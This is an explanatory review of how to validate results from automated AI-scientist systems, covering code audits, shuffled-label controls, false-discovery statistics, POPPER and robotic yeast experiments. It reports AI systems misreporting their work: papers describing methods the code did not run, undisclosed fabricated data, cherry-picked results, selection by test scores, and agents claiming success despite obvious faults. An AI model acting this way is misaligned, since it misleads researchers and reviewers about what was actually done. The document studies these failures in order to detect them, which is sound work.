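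| System | Score reproduced | Method matched code |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |

DeepScientist's scores were nearly always reproducible, but two-thirds of its papers described a different method from the one that produced the scores. AutoResearchClaw did worst, and the formal contracts between its 23 steps could not prevent this because the writing steps had no access to the program's logic. The writing agent invented algorithm names and guessed the method from records of the experiment.

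Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, so they were auditing their own system by their own criteria. They attribute The AI Scientist v2's low alignment figure partly to that system being poorly suited to the tasks. ScientistOne itself had one bad mismatch, in which its paper described a solver with "LLM-guided evolutionary search" but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model.

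### Planting an effect and shuffling it away

A program that implements the experiment faithfully may still be unable to detect the effect. In the label-smoothing experiment, nobody knows the true value of $D$, the gain from smoothing on noisy labels minus the gain on clean ones. But the validator can construct a case with a known answer and check whether the pipeline recovers it.

The cheapest version tests only the analysis code, using invented accuracies:

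| Labels | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 93% |
| Noisy | 70% | 73% |

Smoothing adds 3 points in both rows, so the correct answer is $D = 3 - 3 = 0$, but code that ignores the clean-label runs returns 3. This bug would be harder to notice with the earlier gains of 3 and 0.5 points, because the correct answer of 2.5 and the faulty answer of 3 both support the hypothesis.

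A fuller version plants an effect in the training data. For this test only, the validator replaces smoothing with a treatment that should certainly help under noise, such as correcting half of the wrong labels. This cuts the share of wrong labels in the noisy data from 20% to 10%, which should raise accuracy, and changes nothing in the clean data, which has no wrong labels. The pipeline should therefore report a positive $D$. If it doesn't, a negative result for smoothing from the same pipeline would be very weak evidence against it. The noise may never have reached the training set, or training may have stopped too early for label quality to matter.

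The planted effect should be about as large as the smallest effect that would support the hypothesis. If correcting half the wrong labels adds 8 points, the test shows that the pipeline can detect an 8-point gain, but not that it can detect the 1-point gain the hypothesis requires. The validator can correct fewer labels until the gain is close to 1 point, then check how often the pipeline detects it.

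Shuffling the labels, by contrast, destroys the real effect, so any effect the pipeline still reports must come from a fault or from chance. The validator shuffles the labels of all the pictures at random before the pipeline splits the data into training and test sets. A picture of a dog may now have the label "ship", and no method can do better than guessing. With ten equally common classes, accuracy should be close to 10% in all four conditions, and $D$ should be close to zero. On 10,000 test pictures, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so an accuracy of 15% would mean that the test labels are leaking into training, perhaps because the code put some pictures in both sets.

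The validator has to shuffle the labels before splitting the data for this test to reveal a leak. If it splits first and shuffles only the training labels, a picture in both sets has a random label in training and its correct label in testing, so accuracy stays near 10% despite the leak. Even in the right order, the test misses pictures that were duplicated in the original collection, because the two copies receive unrelated labels.

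The validator can also shuffle the tags "smoothed" and "plain" among the finished runs at each noise level, which needs no new training. Over many shuffles, the average $D$ should be near zero. Suppose the code mistakenly compares the best of ten smoothed runs on noisy labels with the average of the ten plain ones. If smoothing has no effect and accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten exceeds the average by about 0.77 points. The code will still report a gain of roughly that size after the tags are shuffled.

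A related control is to withhold the data from the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe DiscoveryBench, a benchmark that scores an agent by how closely its final hypothesis matches a reference hypothesis. Llama-3 scored 12.1 when it could analyse the data with code and 11.5 when it had no data. Nearly all of its score came from clues in the question and the data descriptions, so a matching hypothesis did not show that the analysis had tested anything.

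### Baselines, ablations, seeds and reimplementation

Before testing a new method, a validator should reproduce a known result with the old one. Lukasik and colleagues' best gain from smoothing on ImageNet was only 0.69 points. If the validator's classifier trained without smoothing scores 5 points below theirs, some unknown fault is having an effect about seven times as large as the one under study.

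An ablation removes the component that supposedly causes the effect. Here the validator runs the smoothing code with the smoothing rate set to zero. The results should match those of the plain runs. If a gain remains, the two versions differ in something else, such as training time.

Repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, show how much the results vary by chance. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points and one run in each of the four conditions, the standard error of $D$ is 1 point, as large as the minimum effect. The validator also can't estimate that standard deviation, or the standard error of $D$, from a single run per condition. A pipeline that tests many claims also needs to correct for the number of claims tested.

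In an independent reimplementation, a second programmer or agent rebuilds the experiment from the written method without seeing the original code. Agreement between the two versions is strong evidence against coding slips, but weaker if the same model wrote both, since it may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. Disagreement is harder to interpret because the second version may be the faulty one. Agents had low success rates in *PAPERBENCHX*, so when an agent's reimplementation fails, researchers should check both programs before rejecting the original.

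### Four pitfalls in two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether complete research systems avoid well-known methodological errors. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the systems' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place. The researchers controlled the rules, the difficulty and the label errors. They gave the task to two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and looked for four pitfalls.

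To test whether the systems choose convenient benchmarks, the researchers had each one pick four of 20 datasets whose names gave no clue to their difficulty. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly, but when the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share it picked from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

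To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that hadn't seen those labels could reach only about 80% or 70% accuracy. This resembles the shuffled-label test but removes only part of the signal. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 used the test data during training. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it made up, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory made similar undisclosed substitutions in two runs.

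**Misusing metrics.** The task came with two equally suitable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to examples with many shapes and the other to examples with many colours. The researchers placed the label errors so that scores would be lower on one measure. Neither system consistently chose the measure with the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first. It reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where that came first, but usually reported both when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both but sometimes substituted a measure of its own.

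The clearest failure was selecting results after seeing the test scores. The researchers took five completed experiments from one project, which ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores and had each system's internal scoring step choose again. A sound system would make the same choice, since test data should play no part in choosing a method.

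| Share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best experiment, original scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Chose the same experiment, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Chose the worst experiment, original scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Chose the same experiment, test scores reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect these pitfalls. For each one, they gave a Gemini model 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones.

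The improvement is large enough to justify the researchers' recommendation that journals require logs and code for AI-generated papers. But they designed the test so that half the projects were faulty, and they inserted some of the faults by hand. If only 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, the same auditor would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The experiment also supplied the logs and code together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

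The later audit by Meng and colleagues found selective reporting but no score manipulation in The AI Scientist v2. In one project, the selected program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a side experiment with different code. Four of the system's seven score mismatches had this cause. Rerunning the submitted program exposed the problem without requiring an LLM judge to infer it from the logs. The same kinds of checks can also monitor research in progress.

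### Lossfunk's four attempts at autonomous papers

The failures described so far come from systems that finished their papers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes the process in four attempts to produce a paper at Lossfunk, a research group. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans, evaluation, revisions and paper outlines, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work with AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

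Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures:

- *Bias toward training data.* The coding agent kept returning to an outdated game library, even after instructions to use another one. When an unrelated error appeared, it blamed the new library and reinstalled the old one.
- *Implementation drift.* One project was meant to combine a learned model of an environment with a particular kind of tree search. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The agent then dropped the tree search and wrote a simpler, standard method.
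- *Loss of memory and context.* In long sessions the agent forgot earlier decisions and made up new training settings without consulting the plan.
- *Overexcitement.* Agents announced success in spite of obvious faults. In one project, a part of the program that should have learned from rewards had received only zeros.
- *Too little domain knowledge.* The same project went on to compare methods although its baseline performed 95% below established results.
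- *Weak scientific taste.* The tree-search project used one random seed and an environment so easy that both methods had almost no failures to compare.

Drift is especially dangerous in an automated pipeline because it replaces an obvious failure with a program that runs and produces sensible numbers under the old project name, but does something else. In this case, an evaluation agent noticed the substitution by comparing the code with the plan. The reports that overstated success were harder to correct because the evaluators often relied on summaries by the agent that had run the experiment. Trehan and Chopra recommend giving evaluators the raw logs and checking code before it runs.

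The successful project started from a failed hypothesis, which was that a model's answers vary more in meaning when someone tries to trick it past its safety training, so measuring this variation could reveal such attacks. The detector missed 85 to 98% of them, largely because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words. The pipeline then changed its claim to an explanation of why the method fails, and the revised plan tested that explanation on a second benchmark as well.

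Four projects are too few to show how common each failure is, and Trehan and Chopra did not test their remedies separately. The models they used also date from 2025. Their account is most useful as a list of specific faults to look for. Several would have been easy to catch. For example, reproducing the baseline first would have stopped the project with the missing rewards before any comparisons.

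### Proof checkers and the statements they certify

A proof checker such as Lean is the strongest validator for claims that can be stated as theorems. The user writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It needs no test data, random seeds or LLM judge, and it rejects any proof with a gap. A generator can therefore submit thousands of proofs without raising the chance that a false theorem gets through.

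*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that AI systems using formal proof tools advanced from olympiad problems in 2025 to research-level proofs in number theory and fluid dynamics in 2026.

Lean's certificate applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that *every* flow that starts out smooth stays smooth, but the formal version requires only that *at least one* flow does. A fluid at rest with no force on it satisfies this version because it never moves. Lean would correctly accept the short proof, but a summary claiming that the harder theorem was proved would be wrong.

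Formalisation can also expose an overlooked assumption. The earlier two-class formula for the smoothing rate that compensates for a share $e$ of flipped labels divides by $1 - 2e$. A theorem that this rate works for every $e$ would fail the check. When $e = 0.5$, the labels carry no information, and no rate can recover the clean classifier if the best rate for clean labels is below 1. The author would have to exclude that case. Even then, the theorem would be about average labels, and experiments would still be needed to test whether smoothing improves a real network's accuracy.

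Someone who understands the problem therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, though not necessarily the proof. Some tests for experimental code have close equivalents here. The reader can ask for proofs of simple cases with known answers, which is much like planting an effect. The reader can also ask for an example that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions at once, because contradictory assumptions allow a proof of anything. Another test is to change the statement into one that should be false. If the same proof still works, the formal version does not capture the intended claim.

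## Testing whether a hypothesis is true when machines propose thousands

A validator with correct code and a faithful experiment will still accept some false hypotheses by chance. This matters little for a laboratory that tests three ideas a year, but a pipeline that tests thousands will accept dozens of false ones. The share of accepted hypotheses that are true depends on the base rate (the share of tested hypotheses that are true), the test's power (the chance that a true hypothesis passes) and its false-positive rate (the chance that a false one passes).

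### The share of accepted hypotheses that are true

Take $N$ hypotheses with base rate $b$, and a test with power $w$ and false-positive rate $\alpha$. Then $Nb$ hypotheses are true, and $Nbw$ of them pass. The other $N(1-b)$ are false, and $N(1-b)\alpha$ of those pass as well. Dividing the true passes by all the passes cancels $N$ and gives the precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,w}{b\,w + (1-b)\,\alpha}.$$

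With a power of 0.8 and the customary threshold of 0.05, the formula gives the 64% from the earlier example, where 100 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, and a much lower figure when only 20 are:

| | 100 of 1,000 are true | 20 of 1,000 are true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses accepted | 80 | 16 |
| False hypotheses accepted | 45 | 49 |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

Passing the test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by $w/\alpha$, which is 16 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49. An accepted hypothesis is more likely true than false only if the base rate is above 1 in 17, or about 6%.

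If the pipeline lowers the threshold to 0.005 and keeps the power at 0.8, it accepts 16 of the 20 true hypotheses and about 5 false ones, a precision of 77%. Each test then needs about 70% more data, and the total increase would be enough for 700 extra tests at the old threshold. Retesting only the 65 hypotheses that passed at 0.05 takes less data. A retest on new data at the same threshold leaves about 13 true hypotheses and two or three false ones, which raises precision to 84% but loses three more true hypotheses.

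The $\alpha$ in the formula is the actual rate at which false hypotheses pass, which can be far above the threshold written in the code. Bugs and the selective reporting that auditors found in AI scientist systems both raise it. If a fault in the validator lets through 2% of false hypotheses regardless of the data, about 20 of the 980 false ones will pass no matter how strict the threshold is, and precision cannot exceed 45%.

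### Controlling false discoveries in a batch

Most corrections for the number of tests start from the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with a threshold of 0.05, each of 1,000 hypotheses would need a p-value below 0.00005. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false hypothesis below 5%, which is usually stricter than necessary for a pipeline whose results are tested further.

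A looser standard is the false discovery rate, the average share of false hypotheses among those accepted. The statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for controlling it in 1995. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $k$ with $k\alpha/m$. It then finds the largest rank whose p-value is at or below its bar, and accepts that hypothesis and every one ranked above it. In an invented batch of ten hypotheses with a target of 5%:

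| Rank | p-value | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.030 to 0.050 |

The procedure accepts four hypotheses. Bonferroni would accept two, and an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would accept five.

The extra precision means missing more true hypotheses. Suppose again that each of 1,000 tests has 80% power at the 0.05 threshold, and that the test statistics follow a bell curve. With 100 true hypotheses, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept roughly 39 of them, along with two false ones. With 20 true hypotheses, it would accept only three or four of them. A generator that supplies fewer true hypotheses therefore also makes each one harder to accept. The procedure's guarantee holds on average over many batches, and it requires p-values that are independent or rise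 and fall together in certain ways. Variants of one idea tested on one dataset may not meet that condition.

Automated pipelines already test enough hypotheses for false ones to pass by chance. *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) describes two agents that tested 183 hypotheses in 63 rounds. Every positive finding had to pass at least one permutation test, which repeats the analysis on shuffled data, and the pipeline dropped a line of inquiry after two negative results in a row. A permutation test helps distinguish a single result from noise, but at a 5% threshold, 183 false hypotheses would still produce about nine passes. The two-failure rule also gives each false idea at least two attempts, which raises its chance of passing to nearly 10% if the attempts are independent.

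### Hypotheses that arrive without end

A pipeline that runs continuously has no complete list to sort. It must decide on hypothesis 40 before hypothesis 41 exists, and the decision may determine what hypothesis 41 is. Online procedures handle this by spending an error budget over time. One simple rule sets the threshold for test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1} + 1),$$

where $R_{t-1}$ is the number of hypotheses accepted so far, and the weights $\gamma_t$ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$ would do. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first threshold is 0.025. The tenth is 0.00045 if the pipeline has accepted nothing, and 0.0018 if it has accepted three hypotheses. Each acceptance loosens the rule because one false discovery matters less among many. But the weights keep shrinking, so a true hypothesis proposed late needs much stronger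 evidence than it would have needed at the start.

*Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) applied online control to loops in which an accepted change becomes the starting point for later ones, which makes a false acceptance more damaging. In one simulation, every candidate was worthless, and each was evaluated with a sound statistical test but no correction for the number of candidates. By the 500th candidate, the chance of at least one false acceptance was 99.9%.

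The choice of rule greatly affects how many real improvements are accepted. Guo found that when 5% of 500 candidates were real improvements, the simple rule above, adapted to a different measure of evidence, accepted 62% of the real improvements. Newer rules that recover part of the budget after each acceptance accepted 89%. All of these rules kept the false discovery rate below 0.1%.

Strict control did not always produce the best final result. In a simulated 20-step search, one approach accepted a change whenever its average gain was large enough in two different test environments. On average, about 3% of its acceptances were false, but its final score in the second environment (0.705) was higher than that of the best version of Guo's controlled method (0.657). That version made no false acceptances in 5,000 runs but missed three-quarters of the real improvements. A few mistakes may be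 acceptable in a loop that only needs a good program at the end, but a scientific claim that other people will build on calls for more caution.

### Why held-out data wears out

These corrections assume that the data used to test each hypothesis did not influence it. A held-out set no longer meets this condition once the generator uses its scores to propose hypotheses.

An extreme case shows how misleading those scores can become. Suppose 10,000 held-out pictures carry one of two labels, assigned by coin flip, so no program can be right more than half the time on new pictures. An agent submits 1,000 programs that guess at random and receives the score of each. By chance, a typical score differs from 50% by about 0.4 percentage points. The agent keeps the programs that scored above 50%, reverses the answers of the rest and takes the majority vote of all 1,000. The vote is right on about 60%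 of the held-out pictures, twenty standard errors above chance, but still on only 50% of new ones. A loop that keeps every small gain on one held-out set also pushes its score above its true accuracy, though more slowly and even if the agent doesn't intend it.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which places an algorithm between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst may do anything with the training data. The algorithm compares each hypothesis's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Only hypotheses that fit the training data too closely therefore use up much of the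 budget.

According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, and that number grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The paper proposes an alternative that returns only yes or no, which reveals less per question than an estimated p-value does. For machine learning experiments, where new data can be cheap, it may be easier to replace the held-out set with newly collected data.

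In Guo's simulations, every candidate was exactly at the threshold of being useful, so any acceptance was false. When the program fixed a candidate before looking at the decisive data, 0.052% passed. When it used that data to choose the best-looking of 64 variants and then tested the winner on the same data, 3.8% passed, about 73 times as many. With 20 true hypotheses in 1,000 and a power of 0.8, that increase would lower precision from 97% to 30%. When the program chose the same way but tested the winner on fresh data, 0.063% passed.

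### POPPER and the multiplication of evidence

Many hypotheses are too broad for a single test. The hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal, has implications for which proteins bind to each other, which genes are active together and which mutations accompany immune disorders. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin et al., 2025) describes POPPER, a system that tests such implications one after another and combines the results. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that evidence can refute a scientific claim but never prove it. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, which here is the claim that ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2 production.

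1. A design agent derives a measurable implication and states what the data should look like if the null hypothesis is true. It sees the names and columns of the available datasets but not their contents.
2. A relevance checker, which is another LLM, rates how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the smaller one. POPPER discards weak tests and asks for another.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis, and returns a p-value.
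4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by those from earlier rounds.
5. If the product reaches $1/\alpha$, POPPER accepts the hypothesis and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a fixed limit.

An e-value is a number, calculated from the data, that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null. If the null is true, the odds give the bettor no advantage, so a large payout would be surprising. By Markov's inequality, the chance that an e-value $E$ reaches $1/\alpha$ under the null is at most $\alpha$, so rejecting the null only when $E$ is at least 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%.

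One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value from this formula is exactly 1. A p-value of 0.25 gives $e = 1$ and leaves the running product unchanged, while a p-value of 1 gives $e = 0.5$ and halves it. If three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01, their e-values are 5, 2.5 and 5. The running product is 5 after the first test, 12.5 after the second and 62.5 after the third, which is above the threshold of 20.

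With a fixed e-value threshold of 20, the system can check the evidence after every round. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a validator that runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 accepts a false hypothesis about 23% of the time. The drawback of e-values is that each test supports a weaker conclusion. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or less to reach the threshold.

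In the ZAP70 example, the allowed error rate was 10%, so the threshold for the product was 10. The first test looked for physical binding between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which made the product 0.5. The second looked for genes that are active together, and its p-value of 0.0088 raised the product to 2.67. The third test gave no result. The fourth, on rare mutations and immune traits, gave a p-value of 0.00047, and the product reached 30.78. That figure fits the formula only if the third test also halved the product, as a p-value of 1 would.

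### What has to hold for the guarantee

Huang and colleagues state three conditions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every smaller test must be true as well.
- Each e-value must average at most 1 under its null hypothesis, given everything the agents have already seen, and the agents' training must be independent of the data.
- The decision to stop may depend only on results already in hand.

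Software can enforce the stopping condition. The independence condition is harder to meet with public data, even if the rows are hidden from the design agent, because its language model may have learned which genes are associated from papers about the same datasets.

Related observations can also break the guarantee. In another of Guo's simulations, the observations came in clusters of near-copies, with a correlation of 0.95 within each cluster. A worthless candidate passed 73% of the time when the program counted every observation as new evidence, and 1.3% of the time when it counted each cluster once. A test of an image classifier would have this problem if it counted ten photographs of the same dog as ten separate observations.

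The first condition, that the smaller test must be relevant to the main claim, depends on judgement. Suppose ZAP70 has no effect on interleukin-2, so the main null hypothesis is true, but ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as interleukin-2 genes for some other reason. A test for shared activity would give a tiny p-value and a large e-value, both correctly calculated, and POPPER would accept a false claim.

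### How well POPPER performed

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on existing datasets from six fields: biology, sociology, economics, engineering, the humanities and the study of science itself. One collection, DiscoveryBench, supplied 86 hypotheses from published research. Two others covered hypotheses about which genes regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma, and drew on 22 tables with about 85 million records. To get false hypotheses, the researchers shuffled the columns of the data. They allowed an error rate of 10%. Each cell shows the share of false hypotheses accepted, then the share of true ones accepted.

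| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| A coding agent without POPPER's statistics | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 0.0% / 2.0% |

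POPPER's error rates stayed close to the target, and it found far more true hypotheses than the plain coding agent. Removing the relevance checker roughly quadrupled the error rate on interleukin-2, even though the e-values were calculated the same way. So POPPER's reliability depends heavily on an LLM's relevance judgments. Three of the researchers rated 90 proposed tests and found 77% strongly relevant, while the checker rated about 85% that way. The two sets of ratings correlated only moderately (0.55).

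Applying the base-rate formula to POPPER's interleukin-2 figures gives a precision of 44% at a base rate of 10%, and 13% at a base rate of 2%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if every hypothesis given to POPPER were false, every acceptance would be wrong. They suggest a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, but did not test it.

Shuffled data is also an easy test, because shuffling removes both the real effect and the misleading correlations that make false hypotheses look true in biology. Error rates on unshuffled data could well be higher, and measuring them would require hypotheses that other evidence has already shown to be false.

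The results also depended on the model, which was Claude Sonnet 3.5 in most of the experiments. With the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. With OpenAI's o1, it accepted 3% of the false ones but only 34% of the true ones. These models date from 2024, and later ones probably write better tests. Among 128 failed runs, the most common fault was misreading a p-value (36%), followed by choosing tests too weak to settle the question (28%). In one run, the agent studied a gene's activity in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that may not produce interleukin-2, and counted a very small p-value there as evidence about interleukin-2.

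Nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians tested 18 of the same interleukin-2 hypotheses as POPPER, two each. Half of the hypotheses were false. The experts could look up programming questions but not the hypotheses. Their error rates and power did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but POPPER finished 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. With so few hypotheses, the study could have detected only a very large difference in accuracy, so it is good evidence that POPPER is faster than experts but weak evidence that it is as accurate.

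### Claims about cause and effect

Correcting for luck doesn't remove bias from the data. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, the drug will appear to cause deaths, and adding more patients only makes the p-value smaller. Analyzing patient records like these requires an assumption about how patients came to receive the drug, and the records alone usually can't confirm it.

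If a study finds that wages rose by 5% in towns with a job-training programme and by 3% in towns without it, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if wages would have grown equally fast in both groups without the programme, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Software can calculate the 2 points without error even when the assumption is false.

*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* describes ARA, the system mentioned earlier that checks its analysis code on synthetic data. One agent proposes a study design, and a reviewer agent challenges its assumptions for at least two rounds. ARA then generates one dataset in which the assumptions hold and up to three in which one is violated. For the wage study, a violated dataset could contain a programme that has no effect, in towns where wages were already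 growing 2 points faster. To pass, the code must detect that earlier difference in growth rather than report a 2-point effect without a warning. A separate agent repairs failing code for up to 12 rounds.

The researchers ran ARA on 33 studies with real data, each with a precisely worded question and a vague one. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single analysis script for each question. Validation did not consistently improve numerical accuracy. ARA's average error relative to the benchmark answers was 30% on precise questions, compared with 39% for the single scripts, but the single scripts were more accurate on vague questions.

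ARA did change the kind of mistake, mainly because it more often gave no confidence interval. This happened 11 times on precise questions, against 7 for the single script, and 13 times on vague ones, against 5. Some of those gaps came from scripts that crashed. In other cases ARA reported that the data lacked something the design required, such as a record of who had received the treatment, or it described a correlation instead of making a causal claim. ARA never reported an interval on the opposite side of zero from the benchmark's, while the single script did so once, on a vague question, but one reversal in 33 is too few to show that ARA is safer.

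Such an objection is valuable if it is right, but it comes from another model call, and the researchers say experts must review each one. A stronger test would include questions that the data cannot answer and count how often each system declines to answer them. ARA also cost about $12 to $13 per question, compared with roughly 15 cents for the single script. The extra expense is justified if it prevents one false medical claim, but not if most of ARA's warnings are spurious.

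Researchers disagree about how much of this work agents should do. *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues that agents may inspect data and explain methods but should not supply causal links or conclusions, because a model's answer may come from associations in text instead of evidence. ARA, by contrast, lets its agents propose the assumptions as well as the tests. *CausalVerify* (2026) focuses on evaluation and argues that a check should cover the whole executed analysis and confirm that it estimates the intended causal quantity. Otherwise, code for the job-training study might compute the effect on people who completed the programme when the question was about everyone offered a place.

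### When each test is a slow physical experiment

In mathematics and program search, checking a candidate takes negligible compute, so a system can generate huge numbers of them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes each test in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. The main problem is then choosing which few tests to run, rather than correcting for thousands of them.

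*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that runs on Eve, a successor to the robot scientist Adam. Like Adam, it studies baker's yeast. A pattern-finding program extracted logical rules from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, and a statistical model linked those rules to amino acid levels in yeast strains that each lacked one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, such as "cells with less arginine resist caffeine better".

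Eve grows the yeast for 20 hours per experiment. Testing all 1,933 hypotheses one plate at a time would take more than four years, so for each of several amino acids, the system chose the hypothesis with the most support in earlier data. Agents running on GPT-4o designed the experiments, people checked them for safety and occasionally moved plates, and robots did most of the rest. Each experiment combined a stress, such as caffeine, with an amino acid supplement, and had up to ten replicates per condition. As a negative control, it also included a different amino acid that the model predicted would have no effect. Afterwards, a mass spectrometer measured whether the supplement had built up inside the cells.

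Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine hypotheses. Tests of six showed a clear effect on the yeast's resistance to stress, and three of those effects went in the predicted direction. Guessing the direction at random would do as well on average, but six cases are far too few to conclude that the predictions were worthless. Only the arginine hypothesis was consistent with all of its test results. Adding arginine made caffeine more harmful, arginine built up in the cells as intended, and the control amino acid had a smaller effect.

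The extra measurements made the failures more informative. Glutamate made the chemical spermine more harmful, as predicted, but the measurements did not clearly show the predicted mechanism, a rise in glutamate inside the cells. Another substance that the cells make from glutamate may be responsible. A system that measured only growth would have counted this as a full success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a physical test is only as strong as its measurements, because the loop cannot detect a fault that it doesn't measure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that the range of available interventions also limits the conclusions from laboratory systems in biology.

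In another experiment, lysine protected yeast from the stress of a strong sugar solution, although the hypothesis predicted the opposite. After a different hypothesis, about glutamate and formic acid, failed, the system used a statistical model to search the resulting data for substances linked to better growth, and the model picked out aminoadipate. In a new experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the cells from formic acid, improving growth by about 7% per millimolar. However, the level of aminoadipate inside the cells changed in the opposite direction from the prediction, so how it protects them is also unknown.

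A closed loop includes this step from a result to a revised hypothesis and a new test. The 2026 review *Virtual cells* distinguishes closed loops from ordinary experimental validation, in which a laboratory confirms a prediction but the result does not change the model. Complete closed loops remain rare in virtual-cell research.

The Chalmers team tested its last hypothesis without a new experiment. The hypothesis was that the amino acid proline would lower resistance to formic acid. Proline had been the negative control in the aminoadipate experiment, so the database already contained the relevant measurements, which showed no such decrease. Reusing them is sound here because they played no part in producing the hypothesis. If later hypotheses come from patterns in the same database, it will become less reliable for testing them, like any held-out set that is reused this way.

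Chalmers announced the work on 30 September 2026 as *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026). In the announcement, two of the researchers say that such systems will assist scientists for now, not replace them. Of the nine hypotheses, one was a complete match, which supports the researchers' modest view better than it supports the claim in the title.

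When tests are slow, it also helps to choose experiments that can distinguish between competing explanations. Suppose one hypothesis is that glutamate itself makes spermine more harmful, and another is that a product of glutamate does. A second growth experiment with glutamate could not distinguish between the two, but adding the suspected product might. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) runs a loop that chooses each experiment for how well it can distinguish between the current hypotheses. On benchmarks in physics, chemistry and gene regulation, it recovered the correct mechanisms with fewer experiments than earlier methods. Its performance still depends on the hypotheses the model proposes, because the experiments can only select among those.

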